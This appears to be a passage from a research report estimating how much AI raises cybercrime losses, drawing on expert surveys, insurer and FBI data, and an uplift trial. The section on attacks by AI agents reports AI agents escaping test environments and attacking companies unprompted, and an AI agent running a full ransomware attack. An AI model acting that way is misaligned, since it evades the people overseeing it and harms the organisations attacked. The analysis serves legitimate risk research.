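Murray and colleagues also ran a study with human experts for the small-firm ransomware scenario. They approached 43 cybersecurity specialists with good track records or experience of similar studies, and nine accepted. The study used a version of the Delphi method, in which people estimate alone, discuss their reasons and then estimate again. In each round, each expert gave 50 sets of answers, one for each of ten factors at each of five levels of difficulty. Each set included a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and the expert's confidence that the truth lay between them.

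The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of gangs or the damage per attack, than about probabilities. Their disagreement about quantities also grew as the imagined AI became more capable. Murray and colleagues point out that this could be because a probability can't exceed 100%, while a quantity has no upper limit. One expert could expect 15 gangs and another 150. Even so, a tenfold disagreement about any quantity makes the total uncertain by the same factor.

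An expert whose estimate is far from everyone else's has reason to be less certain and should give a wider range. The experts did this inconsistently. Murray and colleagues measured the correlation between the width of an expert's range and the distance from the group's average, and found that it ran from 0.08 to 0.8, with a mean of 0.38. One expert apparently ignored the baseline for a factor and gave a value three times lower, and another gave the same answer for every level of difficulty.

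The simulated experts' probability estimates differed from the humans' by no more than 6% on average, but their estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. When Murray and colleagues combined all the factors, the humans' estimates in some cases gave an increase in total harm more than ten times as large as the simulated experts' did. The multiplier of 2.5 may therefore be far lower than one from the human panel, and there is no outcome data to show which group was closer. The simulated experts agreed more with each other, but this isn't evidence of accuracy because all five were the same AI model.

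### Why did harm fall in two scenarios?

Expected harm rose in seven of the nine scenarios at the October 2025 level. It fell for espionage by a leading state and for ransomware against large firms, partly because the simulated experts thought that the AI tools of the time could mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. This may be true of elite teams, but they could stop using a tool that made them worse, as the simulated experts partly recognised.

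The rest of the explanation is a statistical accident. For quantities, the model calculates a mean from the lowest possible value, the most likely value and the highest possible value:

mean = (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) ÷ 6

Murray and colleagues report that the simulated experts often gave narrower, more symmetric ranges than the baseline in these scenarios. This can lower the estimate of harm by accident. For example, if the baseline number of gangs ranges from 1 to 40, with 10 most likely, the mean is (1 + 4 × 10 + 40) ÷ 6 = 13.5. If a simulated expert keeps 10 as the most likely number but gives a range of 5 to 15, the mean falls to 10. Expected harm then drops by about a quarter, although nobody thinks that AI reduced the number of gangs.

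"Seven of nine" is therefore weak evidence about where AI helps. The accident lowers the estimated uplift, so removing it might raise the count to eight or nine. But the human panel worked on only one scenario, so the other eight lack that comparison. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions, and suggest using the results to see directions and set priorities. Even that use needs care, because the same accident can change how the scenarios rank.

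The October 2025 level is also out of date. According to Halstead and Righetti, frontier models were good at finding flaws but weak at exploiting them when GovAI ran its survey, between July 2025 and January 2026. They write that exploit development improved dramatically in 2026 with Claude Mythos. For software exploitation, the saturated level now probably better represents the strongest models, though a benchmark that a model has nearly completed can't measure how far the model's abilities extend beyond it.

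Attackers may not be able to use the strongest models, but Murray and colleagues assume they have complete access to an AI system's dangerous abilities, either by getting around its safeguards or by altering a model they can download. They suggest that later versions could multiply their estimates by the chance of such access. If that chance were 30%, the $156 million that state-of-the-art AI adds in the ransomware scenario would shrink to about $47 million. They also leave out improvements in defence because they think attackers probably adopt AI faster than defenders.

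### The worm survey

Halstead and Righetti's worm study uses far fewer inputs. They chose a simple model because extra parts are hard to check when data are sparse, and errors in those parts can reinforce each other. They ask how much more damage worms would do if AI enabled a quarter of individual professional hackers to build elite exploits in three months, which is the test in their survey.

The model divides attackers into five classes, from hobbyists to leading states. For each class, it multiplies the chance that its members could launch a data-damaging worm by the chance that at least one of them would want to. This gives the chance p of an attack from that class in a year. The chance of an attack from any class is:

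P(attack) = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)(1 − p₄)(1 − p₅)

Multiplying this chance by the damage from one attack gives the expected damage. In an invented example with only two classes, states have a 10% chance of releasing a worm in a given year and individuals have a 0.5% chance. The combined chance is 1 − 0.90 × 0.995 = 10.5%. If AI raises the chances to 12% for states and 25% for individuals, the combined chance becomes 1 − 0.88 × 0.75 = 34%. If each worm does $10 billion in damage, expected damage rises from about $1 billion to $3.4 billion a year. Most of the added harm comes from individuals, who contributed almost nothing to expected damage before.

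This model uses the record mainly for its damage figure. Halstead and Righetti set that figure themselves from past worms, because they considered it more a question of economics than of cybersecurity. They asked respondents to estimate the capability and willingness of each class, and gave them all a 16-page summary of the evidence to inform their answers. They removed their own probability estimates from the summary so that respondents wouldn't copy them.

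Halstead and Righetti invited 33 people and paid each participant roughly $700 on average. They recruited experts who were easy to reach rather than a representative group. The first wave, in July and August 2025, had eight cybersecurity experts and 13 "superforecasters" (people who have scored highly in geopolitical forecasting tournaments). The second, in December 2025 and January 2026, had 13 superforecasters but only four experts. With four experts, the median is the average of the middle two answers, so one person can change it a lot.

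Halstead and Righetti conclude from the model that AI that met their test would add roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year in expected damage from the first major worm. They also asked respondents to estimate the risk without the model. The respondents' median estimate of the chance of at least one worm causing at least $10 billion in damage in 2026 roughly tripled. Their median estimate of yearly damage from all such worms rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars.

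These direct estimates imply more added harm than the model does. If "tens of billions" means at least $20 billion, a doubling to that level adds at least $10 billion, and a fivefold rise to it adds at least $16 billion. The estimates differ partly because the model covers only the first worm, while the direct estimates include later ones. Halstead and Righetti left later worms out of the model because the first could either prompt better security or inspire imitators.

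The respondents' baseline, which assumes that AI stops improving, is also at least five times the historical average. Dividing $20 billion by two to five gives a baseline of $4 billion to $10 billion a year, while the $11 billion that Halstead and Righetti attribute to the two 2017 worms averages about $0.7 billion a year from 2009 to 2023.

The respondents may have had good reasons to choose a baseline above the historical average. Fifteen years is too short to include many rare, enormous attacks, and the AI of 2025 might already have raised the risk. But if their ratio is right and the historical average is the better baseline, AI would add only $0.7 billion to $2.9 billion a year. When a survey asks for total damage in both scenarios, respondents can replace the record with their own baseline, often without anyone noticing. Asking only for the ratio would separate the estimate of AI's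 effect from the choice of baseline.

The model also treats every attacker in a class as equally capable, which could make its estimate too low. A 25% capability therefore means a one-in-four chance that the whole class can build a worm. If four professional hackers want to release one, and each independently has a 25% chance of being able to, the chance that at least one of them can is 1 − 0.75⁴ = 68%, but the model gives 25%. Halstead and Righetti say that, in retrospect, a separate input for the number of attackers might have been better. AI's main effect in their scenario is to let many individuals do what few could do before, so this simplification could leave out much of the added harm.

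Respondents disagreed most about how willing states are to release worms and how capable the middle classes of attacker are. Neither question can be settled using data on old worms, because only two of the recent ones came from states and the record contains few failures. In the default scenario, anyone can download the AI model, and it has no safeguards. The median respondent in each group expected less risk if the company kept control of the model or gave selected defenders a four-month head start, but respondents disagreed widely about how much less.

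### Using incidents without dollar figures

Google DeepMind's 2025 framework, by Rodriguez and colleagues, doesn't estimate losses, so it avoids most of the problems with loss records. According to Murray and colleagues, it uses more than 12,000 real incidents in which attackers used or tried to use AI. The records come from Google's threat researchers and its security company Mandiant. Rodriguez and colleagues used them to choose representative attacks in categories including phishing, malware, floods of traffic and attacks on previously unknown flaws.

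They then measured uplift as how much AI saves at the most expensive stages of an attack. For example, suppose one stage takes 40% of an attack's resources and AI halves its cost. The attack becomes 20% cheaper, and the same budget pays for 25% more attempts (1 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25). That would add at most $26 million a year to the $104 million ransomware baseline if the new attempts did as well as the old ones and gangs kept their budgets the same.

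A list of incidents is good evidence of what attackers try, and an error in the average loss can't affect it. But it can lead to the wrong priorities for preventing harm, because frequent attacks may do little damage. The incidents of attempted AI use also come only from attackers whom Google or Mandiant noticed, so the most careful attackers are probably missing.

Murray and colleagues started from the same categories but found them incomplete for estimating harm. Phishing, for example, is only one step in an attack, so they worked with experts to describe whole attacks. Rodriguez and colleagues' approach is well suited to deciding which AI abilities to test. A company that also has to compare the result with a harm threshold would need to add a baseline, which would introduce the errors that the approach had avoided.

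### Has anyone checked the results?

| | SaferAI | GovAI worm study | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| From records | Starting points for counts, payments and recovery costs | Damage from past worms, and evidence about who released them | Which types of attack to study |
| From experts | Most chances of success and all uplift | Attackers' capability and willingness, and direct estimates of risk | Which stages take the most resources |
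| Result | Dollars a year for each scenario | Dollars a year from worms | Savings for attackers |
| Check against events | One baseline roughly fits total ransom payments; no check on uplift | Forecast dates for the AI capability look late; no check on damage | No forecast of harm to check |

The GovAI study's forecast of when the capability will arrive has come closest to being checked against events, and its median dates of 2029 and 2031 already look conservative. Halstead and Righetti don't think AI has passed their test, because nobody had released a version of Mythos without strong safeguards when they wrote, but they find it hard to rule out that such a version would pass. This is some evidence that respondents underestimated the speed of AI progress. It doesn't show that they underestimated the damage, which also depends on defenders and on how many people want to release a worm.

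Events in 2026 will also provide little evidence about whether Murray and colleagues' forecasts for that year were right. Suppose someone puts the chance of a $10 billion worm that year at 5% without the capability and 15% with it. A year with no such worm would be almost equally likely under both, at 95% and 85%. Frequent crimes such as ransomware attacks on small firms would provide evidence faster, but Murray and colleagues would first need a consistent count of those attacks, and their sources define an attack differently.

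Researchers could also run controlled trials, giving some participants an AI model, withholding it from others and comparing how often each group completes a step of an attack. Murray and colleagues say such trials would be better than relying on benchmark scores, but that they are expensive, can't realistically cover a leading state's espionage, and measure only AI that already exists. A trial could replace a guess about the chance of success with a measurement, but it couldn't measure how many new gangs would form. The human experts disagreed more about quantities of that kind than about any probability.

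## Has AI's effect shown in the loss data, and could it?

Crimes that involve AI now appear in the loss data, but no loss series shows how much harm AI has added. A moderate effect could easily go unnoticed. The FBI's yearly loss total has grown by at least 21% every year since 2020, and once by 64%, so a year in which AI added 20% could look ordinary.

### What victims told the FBI

Losses reported to the FBI rose 26% in 2025, to $20.9 billion. The FBI also counts complaints that mention AI. In 2025 there were 22,364 of these (2.2% of all complaints), with losses of $893 million (4.3% of all losses). Investment scams account for $632 million of those losses. Only 16 ransomware complaints mentioned AI, and they reported no losses. Across the FBI's five hacking categories, complaints that mention AI reported $6.3 million in losses, or 1.2% of those categories' total.

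If nobody would have lost any of the $893 million without AI, AI raised reported losses by about 4.5%. The true effect could be larger, because victims often can't tell whether a scammer used AI. The FBI notes that investment scams cost more than $8 billion overall, and concludes that many victims don't realise how much AI may be involved. That is plausible, but the gap between that total and the losses linked to AI isn't evidence for it, since the figures would be the same if the other scammers had used no AI.

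The true effect could also be smaller, because a scammer who writes his messages with a chatbot might have written them himself. If s is the share of losses from crimes that used AI, and c is the share of those losses that wouldn't have happened without it, then:

harm multiplier = 1 ÷ (1 − s × c)

Suppose AI was involved in ten times as much of the loss as victims reported, so that s is 43%. If half of those losses depended on AI, the multiplier is 1.27. If only a tenth did, it is 1.045, the same as before. The FBI's count gives a rough minimum for s but doesn't measure c, the share of AI-involved losses that depended on AI.

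Estimates of s vary widely. Hurley's *How to prepare as cyberinsurers incorporate AI risks* (2025) reports that the Identity Theft Resource Center, an American non-profit, named AI-powered attacks as the root cause of 41% of small-business breaches. Resilience's *2026 Midyear Cyber Risk Report* (2026) puts losses from "AI-specific attack vectors" in the first half of 2026 at zero. Resilience sells cyber insurance, risk software and security services, mostly to mid-size and large companies.

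That zero covers only attacks such as feeding hidden instructions to a victim's AI system, exploiting a model or misusing AI agents. In one of Resilience's own cases, the finance chief of a small financial firm joined a Teams call and heard AI-generated voices of the chief executive and a well-known lawyer discussing an urgent acquisition. The firm wired the money, and Resilience helped it recover the full amount. Even if the money had been lost, the zero would not have changed, because this kind of attack counts as social engineering, which means deceiving a person into helping the attacker.

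In the report, Resilience finds no losses that "can be attributed to AI", but its chief executive says in the press release (Resilience, 2026) that AI is already contributing to losses by making phishing more effective.

### Why did the share from human error rise to 85%?

Resilience traces 85.3% of its clients' losses in the first half of 2026 to someone who fell for a fraudulent message, call or request. Two years earlier the share was 17.7%. It is tempting to credit AI with the rise, but a share can also rise because other losses fall. Resilience publishes enough to work out the dollars:

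losses per 100 policies = claims per 100 policies × share of claims with a loss × average loss

| Half-year | All losses per 100 policies | Share from deceived people | Losses from deceived people | All other losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2024 | $2.64 million | 17.7% | $0.47 million | $2.18 million |
| Second half of 2024 | $2.52 million | 41.3% | $1.04 million | $1.48 million |
| First half of 2025 | $1.93 million | 46.9% | $0.90 million | $1.02 million |
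| Second half of 2025 | $1.22 million | 75.2% | $0.92 million | $0.30 million |
| First half of 2026 | $0.73 million | 85.3% | $0.63 million | $0.11 million |

The share rose almost fivefold, but the dollar amount rose by only a third and was lower than in any of the previous three half-years. Most of the change in the share comes from the drop in losses from attacks on suppliers, which fell from 81.5% of losses in early 2024 to 2.3% in early 2026. In 2024, attacks on Change Healthcare and on CDK Global, which provides software to car dealers, hit many companies at once, but nothing comparable happened in the first half of 2026.

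Most of the 85.3% isn't fraud either. Extortion caused 73% of losses and fraudulent transfers only 9.2%, so attackers must often have deceived an employee to get in and then demanded a ransom. A forecaster who multiplied the whole 85.3% by an estimate of how much AI helps fraudsters would use the wrong baseline.

### Other insurers disagree about the trend

Coalition, which insures more than 100,000 businesses and runs a security platform for them, has published the most detailed evidence on email crime. *AI Is Changing Cybercrime* (Woods, 2026), a December article, draws on Coalition's insurance claims. Overall claims frequency stayed fairly stable from 2022 to 2025, but claims for business email compromise rose 30% in late 2025 and kept rising in 2026. Woods sees growing evidence that AI-enabled automation contributed. In one 2026 claim, an employee sent $190,000 to a Hong Kong bank account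 after a video call with a deepfake of a chief executive.

Coalition had warned in November that AI attacks could raise claims and premiums as such fraud becomes more frequent, according to Underhill (2026), in *Coalition*. That is a forecast, and Coalition's figures for 2025 as a whole don't show higher losses yet. They appear in Help Net Security's *Backup strategies are working, and ransomware gangs are responding with data theft* (2026). Multiplying frequency by average loss gives the cost per policy:

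| Type of claim | Share of policies with a claim | Average loss | Loss per policy | Change in loss per policy from 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business email compromise | 0.47% | $27,000 | $127 | −17% |
| Fraudulent transfer | 0.42% | $141,000 | $592 | −29% |
| Ransomware | 0.32% | $262,000 | $838 | −19% |

Email compromise became 15% more common in 2025, but each case cost 28% less, which Coalition attributes to faster detection. Even a 30% rise in these claims would add only $38 per policy, or 2.4% of the total for the three types. The damage might instead be counted under fraudulent transfers, since 52% of them followed a break-in to an email account. But fraudulent transfers became 18% less frequent.

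The 15% rise isn't very secure statistically. With 100,000 policies, claims rose from roughly 410 to 470, and chance alone would typically move the count by about 7% from one year to the next.

Travelers, another insurer, reports a much larger increase. Its claims for financial fraud and email compromise became 57% more frequent between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, according to *AI Accelerates Cyber Threat Landscape, Poses New Risks for Insurers and Businesses* (Hemenway, 2026). Over the same period, Resilience's figures imply 24% more social engineering claims per 100 policies, but 43% fewer claims for fraudulent transfers. The firms have different customers and claim categories, which probably explains much of this discrepancy, so no single insurer's trend is a safe guide to the whole economy.

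The sharpest rise is in data from Marsh, a broker that arranges insurance for companies. Its clients reported 105 cyber incidents in the last two weeks of October 2026, compared with 48 in the last two weeks of May, according to Claims Journal's *AI Advances Coincide With Sharp Rise in Cyber Incidents, Marsh Data Shows* (2026). Meredith Schnur, who leads Marsh's cyber practice in the US and Canada, said that AI could account for "a significant number of these", but did not say how many.

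If the incidents were independent, chance would almost never produce a gap that large. Even the busiest of about a dozen similar fortnights would typically have around 1.5 times as many incidents as the quietest, not 2.2 times. But incidents often aren't independent, since one breach at a shared supplier can produce dozens of reports in a week. Marsh's figures also count incidents rather than dollar losses, and two fortnights are too few to tell whether October was unusual for the time of year.

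All these firms earn money from cyber insurance, and premiums have fallen since early 2024, according to PYMNTS's *Insurer Beazley Steps Back From Cyber Market as Attacks Surge*, so they have some reason to welcome evidence of rising danger. Firms that also provide security have a reason to report that their own clients are doing better. Both incentives could affect which comparisons the firms publish. RUSI is a British defence think tank that sells neither insurance nor security products, and its *Beyond the Hype* argued that AI was not yet fundamentally reinventing cybercrime.

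### What did the attacks by AI agents cost?

No public loss figure seems to exist for the 2026 incidents in which AI agents broke into real systems. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their agents had escaped test environments and attacked companies without direct human instruction. Reuters' *As AI agents go rogue, cyber insurers are adapting their policies* notes that these incidents caused no reported damage. Resilience calls the harm to one victim, Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, "real" but doesn't estimate its cost.

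There is also no loss figure for JADEPUFFER, a criminal ransomware operation that the security company Sysdig documented. An AI agent did everything from scouting the target to destroying its data. It encrypted 1,342 configuration items with a key that nobody can recover.

An incident with "no reported damage" still costs money, because somebody has to investigate the break-in and replace the stolen passwords. But the cost would hardly show in a national total. A dozen such incidents at $5 million each, about IBM's average for a breach, would add $60 million, or 0.3% of the FBI's 2025 figure.

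The best-documented AI-assisted crime is EvilTokens, a service launched in February 2026 that gave subscribers access to other people's email accounts. Help Net Security's *Microsoft disrupts EvilTokens phishing service that gave criminals access to 12,000 inboxes* (2026) describes how it worked. Victims entered a code on Microsoft's real sign-in page, which let the criminals in without a password. An AI chatbot then read the inbox, found invoices and payment discussions, identified who could move money, suggested whom to impersonate and drafted messages. Subscribers paid $1,500 to join and $500 for each renewal.

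*Nya AI-verktyget avslöjat*, from the Swedish news site Realtid, reports that investigators traced about $1.1 million in payments to the operators, but that Microsoft has not estimated what victims lost. The service reached more than 10,000 organisations. If each lost $27,000, Coalition's average for email compromise, the damage would be $270 million. That estimate is probably too high, because Coalition's average covers only incidents that led to a claim, and many of the inboxes may have yielded nothing. Even if every victim had complained to the FBI, $270 million would have raised the FBI's total of reported losses by only 1.3%.

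### Would an extra 20% stand out?

A simple test is to ask what the FBI series would have looked like if AI had suddenly added 20% to the losses in any one year:

| Year | Reported losses | Growth | Growth with a further 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $4.2 billion | | |
| 2021 | $6.9 billion | 64% | 97% |
| 2022 | $10.3 billion | 49% | 79% |
| 2023 | $12.5 billion | 21% | 46% |
| 2024 | $16.6 billion | 33% | 59% |
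| 2025 | $20.9 billion | 26% | 51% |

If AI had added an extra 20% to total losses in any one of the last three years, that year's growth would have been between 46% and 59%. The total grew by 64% in 2021 and 49% in 2022 without any such jump from AI, so nobody could have identified the affected year from its growth rate.

A rough calculation also suggests that a 20% increase from AI would be hard to detect in a single year's losses. The total grew by about 38% a year on average from 2020 to 2025. If future growth varies as much as past growth did, a 95% range for the next year runs from a fall of 6% to a rise of 102%. If AI added 20% to the total, expected growth would rise from 38% to 65%, well inside that range. AI would have to add almost 50% in a single year to bring expected growth to the top of the range. Using only the last three years, when growth was steadier, narrows the range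 to between 1% and 59%. Expected growth with the extra 20% would then be 52%, still inside the range.

AI's effect will probably arrive gradually, which makes it even harder to see. A 20% rise spread over three years is about 6% a year. The underlying trend is also steep. The Geneva Association (2026), an insurance industry research body, reports that median annual losses from cyber incidents have risen about 15-fold in 15 years, or roughly 20% a year. If AI raised losses by 20%, the increase would look like one year of ordinary growth.

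The table offers weak evidence against a sudden jump in 2025. If AI had added 20% in that year alone, losses would have grown by only 5% without it, far less than in any other year in the table. The table can't rule out an effect that built up gradually.

Other totals are even less stable. British insurers paid £197 million in cyber claims in 2024, up 230% from 2023, while the number of policies grew by 17%, according to PYMNTS. The amount paid per policy therefore nearly tripled.

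Looking at a single type of crime reduces some of the variation, but the results can still be hard to interpret. Losses that victims reported to the FBI from phishing rose from $19 million in 2023 to $216 million in 2025, while phishing complaints fell by 36%. AI could explain this pattern if it made fraudulent messages more convincing, but a few very large cases or reclassified complaints could also explain the rise in losses. Complaints that mention AI account for only $10 million of the $216 million.

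### What else moves the figures?

Even a visible rise in the loss data might not come from AI. At the insurer Resilience, claims per 100 policies rose by about 12 between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026. About five of those 12 extra claims were over wrongful data collection. These claims involve no attacker and are often lawsuits about tracking tools on companies' websites. New reporting rules can also raise the figures even if attacks don't increase.

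Cryptocurrency prices affect the FBI's loss total because 54% of the losses it recorded for 2025 involved cryptocurrency. If thieves steal the same number of coins and the price rises by 30%, the dollar loss from those thefts also rises by 30%. If all the losses involving cryptocurrency rose this much, the FBI's total would rise by 16%. The real effect is smaller, because many victims of investment scams start with a sum in dollars and buy coins only to pay the scammer. But rising prices probably also make fake investments easier to sell.

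Police action reduces losses. In 2025 the FBI warned 3,780 people that they were victims of cryptocurrency investment fraud, 78% of whom hadn't known they were being defrauded, and it estimates that the warnings saved them $226 million. In September 2026 British police arrested two men on suspicion of offences connected with running the AI service EvilTokens, and Microsoft and its partners seized 50 websites. If email fraud falls in late 2026, it will be hard to tell whether the takedown was the cause. Marsh's sharp rise came a month after the takedown, so losing one AI service evidently didn't reduce activity in the wider market.

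Companies are also recovering better. The share of Resilience's clients reporting backups that attackers can't alter rose from 79.9% to 85.2% in a year. About 44% of Coalition's policyholders hit by ransomware paid the ransom in 2024, according to SC Media's *Most cyber insurance claims stem from BEC, fraud, report says* (2025). Only 14% paid in 2025, which would cut total ransoms by two-thirds if nothing else changed.

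Attackers have responded to better backups by stealing data and threatening to publish it, which backups can't prevent. This fits the argument in RUSI's paper that criminals usually innovate when they lose an old source of income, rather than when a new technology appears. A rise in data theft could therefore be a response to better backups, even if some of the thieves use AI.

Defenders use AI as well. The *2026 Cyber Claims Report* from Chubb, another insurer, partly credits AI-driven detection with steadying the frequency of incidents in several countries in 2025. If AI makes attackers 20% more damaging and AI-based defences prevent 20% of the resulting damage, total harm falls by 4% (1.2 × 0.8 = 0.96). This net figure may be enough for a government that wants to know whether AI has made the country less safe. But an AI company deciding whether to restrict a model needs to know how much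 the model helps attackers, which can't be worked out from total harm alone.

### How late do losses appear?

The FBI's 2025 figures, published in April 2026, include no losses from EvilTokens or from the 2026 models that, according to Halstead and Righetti, dramatically improved exploit development. The 26% rise therefore can't reflect the effect of those models.

Insurance claims arrive sooner, but their recorded cost keeps changing. Claims Journal (2026) reports Resilience's argument that attacks are now designed to cause damage that accumulates "over months and years rather than days". Resilience also warns that the recorded cost of its claims from the first half of 2026 will rise as bills and lawsuits come in. Recorded losses from attacks that deceive people are the lowest since early 2024 for that half-year, but if they eventually doubled, they would reach $1.25 million per 100 policies,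 the highest in the table.

Coalition's figures suggest how large such revisions can be. It first put the average ransomware loss in 2024 at $292,000. A year later it said the average had fallen 19% to $262,000 in 2025, which implies a 2024 average of about $323,000. This apparent upward revision of 11% is more than half the size of the 20% effect a forecaster might be looking for. It may reflect costs reported late, but Coalition could also have changed which policies it included.

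Comparing incomplete losses from a recent year with complete losses from an earlier one can hide a rise. If losses grow by 10%, but the newest year is still missing a tenth of its eventual cost, published losses will appear to fall by 1% (1.10 × 0.90 = 0.99). Insurers can correct for this with estimates of how much similar claims grew in the past. Those estimates will be wrong if AI changes the kind of attack, because the full cost of a fraudulent transfer is known quickly, while lawsuits over stolen data can take years.

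### The disappearing baseline

Waiting for better data creates another problem, because every year takes the record further from a world without AI. Suppose attackers who use AI do 50% more harm than they otherwise would, and harm without AI would be $100 million every year:

| Share of attackers using AI | Yearly harm | Rise from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $100 million | |
| 20% | $110 million | 10% |
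| 60% | $130 million | 18% |
| 90% | $145 million | 12% |
| 100% | $150 million | 3% |

When the last attackers adopt AI, annual harm hardly rises, although AI is now adding $50 million a year. Harm then stays flat at $150 million a year, so someone who saw only the later years could easily conclude that AI makes no difference. Multiplying the $150 million by 1.5 to account for AI would count its effect twice and give $225 million.

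One solution is to start from an earlier year and project it forward. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so 2022 is a natural choice for the last year with little AI-assisted crime. But the answer depends on the assumed trend. From 2020 to 2022 the FBI's total grew by 57% a year, and if that had continued, it would have reached about $40 billion in 2025. The actual total was 47% lower, which would mean that AI had nearly halved losses. If losses had instead grown by 20% a year, in line with the Geneva Association's longer trend, the total would have been $17.8 billion, and the actual total was 17% higher than that. The FBI series doesn't show whether either trend is right.

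If a company only needs to know how much harm a new model adds beyond existing AI, recent losses are still the right baseline, as long as the company also measures the model's uplift against existing AI.

### What would make an effect visible?

Mandatory reporting would improve the incident counts. In the United States, a 2022 law known as CIRCIA will require operators of critical infrastructure to report serious cyber incidents once CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, puts a final rule into effect. CISA's April 2024 proposal would cover about 316,000 organisations, which would have to report a substantial incident within 72 hours and a ransom payment within 24. CISA missed its October 2025 deadline for the final rule and moved its target to May 2026.

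The British government introduced its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill in November 2025. As introduced, the bill would require data centres, larger IT suppliers and providers of essential services to report a significant incident within 24 hours and submit a fuller report within 72 hours. The government has separately said it plans to make victims report ransomware attacks.

Such rules reduce uncertainty about how many victims don't report attacks. But three days after an attack, a company rarely knows how much it cost or whether the attacker used AI, so the company would need to file a follow-up report some months later. The rules would still not cover most individual fraud victims, who bear much of the loss. The new data series would also begin when many attackers already use AI, so it could help measure the effect of later models but not of AI as a whole.

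Lukosiute and colleagues suggest looking for indirect signs, such as AI-written code in malware samples. In Sysdig's evidence on JADEPUFFER, for example, the attack code contained reasoning in plain language, and the attacker went from a failed login to a working fix in 31 seconds. Such signs can appear long before any loss data, but they measure how many attackers use AI, not how much more damage those attackers do. They will also become less informative as ordinary programmers use AI for most of their code, because criminals will then copy and adapt AI-written code without using a model themselves.

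Faster attacks are another early sign. Resilience cites the security company CrowdStrike, which found that after breaking into one computer, criminals took an average of 29 minutes to move to another, down from 48 minutes in 2024. This gives defenders less time to respond, but better criminal tools of any kind could have made attacks faster.

The most convincing evidence would come from comparing crimes or victims that AI should affect differently. Hemenway reports that AI has helped criminals overcome language barriers that used to give them away. If so, email fraud should have risen faster in countries whose languages few scammers speak than in English-speaking ones. Attacks that require no writing should not show this gap. A general rise in crime or a change in cryptocurrency prices would affect both groups of countries, so neither would explain the difference. Researchers would need claims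 or police data that use the same definitions in each country and start before late 2022.

EvilTokens allows a smaller test of the same kind. Researchers could compare email fraud that used its sign-in trick with other email fraud before the service launched in February 2026, while it was running, and after the seizures in September. If insurers recorded how the attackers got in, they could make this comparison in dollars, using claims they already hold.

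## How much does an uncertain baseline matter to the forecast?

Uncertainty about the baseline currently matters less than uncertainty about AI's effect. Added harm is the baseline times the proportional rise that AI causes (the harm multiplier minus one), so a baseline that is twice the true value doubles the forecast. But GovAI's interval for the baseline spans a factor of ten, and few forecasters could estimate the rise that precisely.

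### How the two errors combine

GovAI's 90% interval for the yearly cost of cybercrime, which its researchers set by judgement, runs from $100 billion to $1 trillion. A simple way to work with such a range is to treat the cost as log-normal, so that the true figure is as likely to be double the middle estimate or more as it is to be half of it or less. A 90% interval on a bell curve is 3.29 standard deviations wide, so:

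log standard deviation = ln(upper end ÷ lower end) ÷ 3.29

The baseline has a log standard deviation of ln(10) ÷ 3.29 = 0.70. The rise in harm from AI has no comparable interval, because Lukosiute and colleagues leave it to future work. As an illustration, a forecaster might be 90% sure that AI will raise harm by between 5% and 200%. The upper end is 40 times the lower one, so the log standard deviation is ln(40) ÷ 3.29 = 1.12.

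If the two errors are independent, their variances (the squares of the standard deviations) add up:

0.70² + 1.12² = 0.49 + 1.26 = 1.75

Uncertainty in the baseline accounts for 0.49 of the 1.75 variance in the natural log of added harm, or 28%. The standard deviation is the square root of 1.75, or 1.32, so the 90% interval spans a factor of e^(3.29 × 1.32), or about 77. The median is $100 billion a year, and the interval runs from about $11 billion to $880 billion.

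These dollar figures use $316 billion as the middle of the baseline because it is the midpoint of GovAI's interval on a log scale. Using GovAI's central estimate of $500 billion instead would raise them all by 58% but leave the 28% and the factor of 77 unchanged.

The table repeats the calculation for other ranges. The middle column uses a range of $200 billion to $550 billion, treated as a 90% interval. This narrower range comes from the outline of Lukosiute and colleagues' report.

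| 90% range for the rise | Baseline of $100 billion to $1 trillion | Baseline of $200 billion to $550 billion | Baseline known exactly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% to 200% | Factor of 77 | 46 | 40 |
| 10% to 100% | 26 | 12 | 10 |
| 10% to 40% | 15 | 6 | 4 |

Perfect loss data would narrow the forecast only from a factor of 77 to a factor of 40 with the widest range for the rise, but from a factor of 15 to a factor of 4 with the narrowest. Better loss data therefore helps most once forecasters have narrowed the rise to within a factor of ten, the point at which the two inputs contribute equally to the forecast's uncertainty.

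The baseline used to be the larger source of uncertainty in the forecast. Before GovAI's estimate, published figures ranged from tens of billions to tens of trillions of dollars, a factor of about 1,000. If a forecaster had treated that range as a 90% interval, the 90% interval for the added harm would have spanned a factor of about 2,500, and the baseline would have accounted for 78% of the variance. Discarding the worst figures narrows the forecast much more than refining the baseline further would.

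The baseline can matter more to a particular decision than its share of the variance implies. In the illustration, the chance that AI adds more than $100 billion a year is 50%. That chance would fall to 15% if the forecaster learned that the baseline was $100 billion, and rise to 85% if it was $1 trillion. The chance that AI adds more than $1 billion a year is above 99% at either baseline.

The calculation also assumes that the two errors are unrelated, which they may not be. If the true baseline is high because it contains a lot of fraud that AI hardly affects, the percentage rise should be lower. A correlation of −0.5 between the logs would shrink the factor of 77 to about 25, and +0.5 would increase it to about 190. A log-normal rise also can't be negative, so a forecaster who thinks AI might reduce cybercrime overall has to add that possibility separately.

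### What could people do with AI in a controlled trial?

To narrow the range for the rise, we need evidence about how much AI helps attackers. Experts can estimate this uplift, but a randomised trial gives better evidence for the steps it covers. The largest such trial described here was run by RAND for the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports how 157 participants performed between September 2025 and January 2026.

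Half of the participants had access to AI models, including OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, and the other half worked without AI. They ranged from novices to people with technical skills, but all were below expert level in offensive security. They attempted three *attack chains*, which are series of linked tasks that make up an attack. The tasks covered network operations, breaking into operating systems, and finding and exploiting software flaws.

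AI generally made no statistically significant difference to whether participants completed a whole chain. Almost nobody finished the harder chains, with or without AI. On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among technical participants. Among participants who finished a challenge, novices were 2.2 times as fast with AI and technical participants 1.4 times as fast, but these differences were not significant either.

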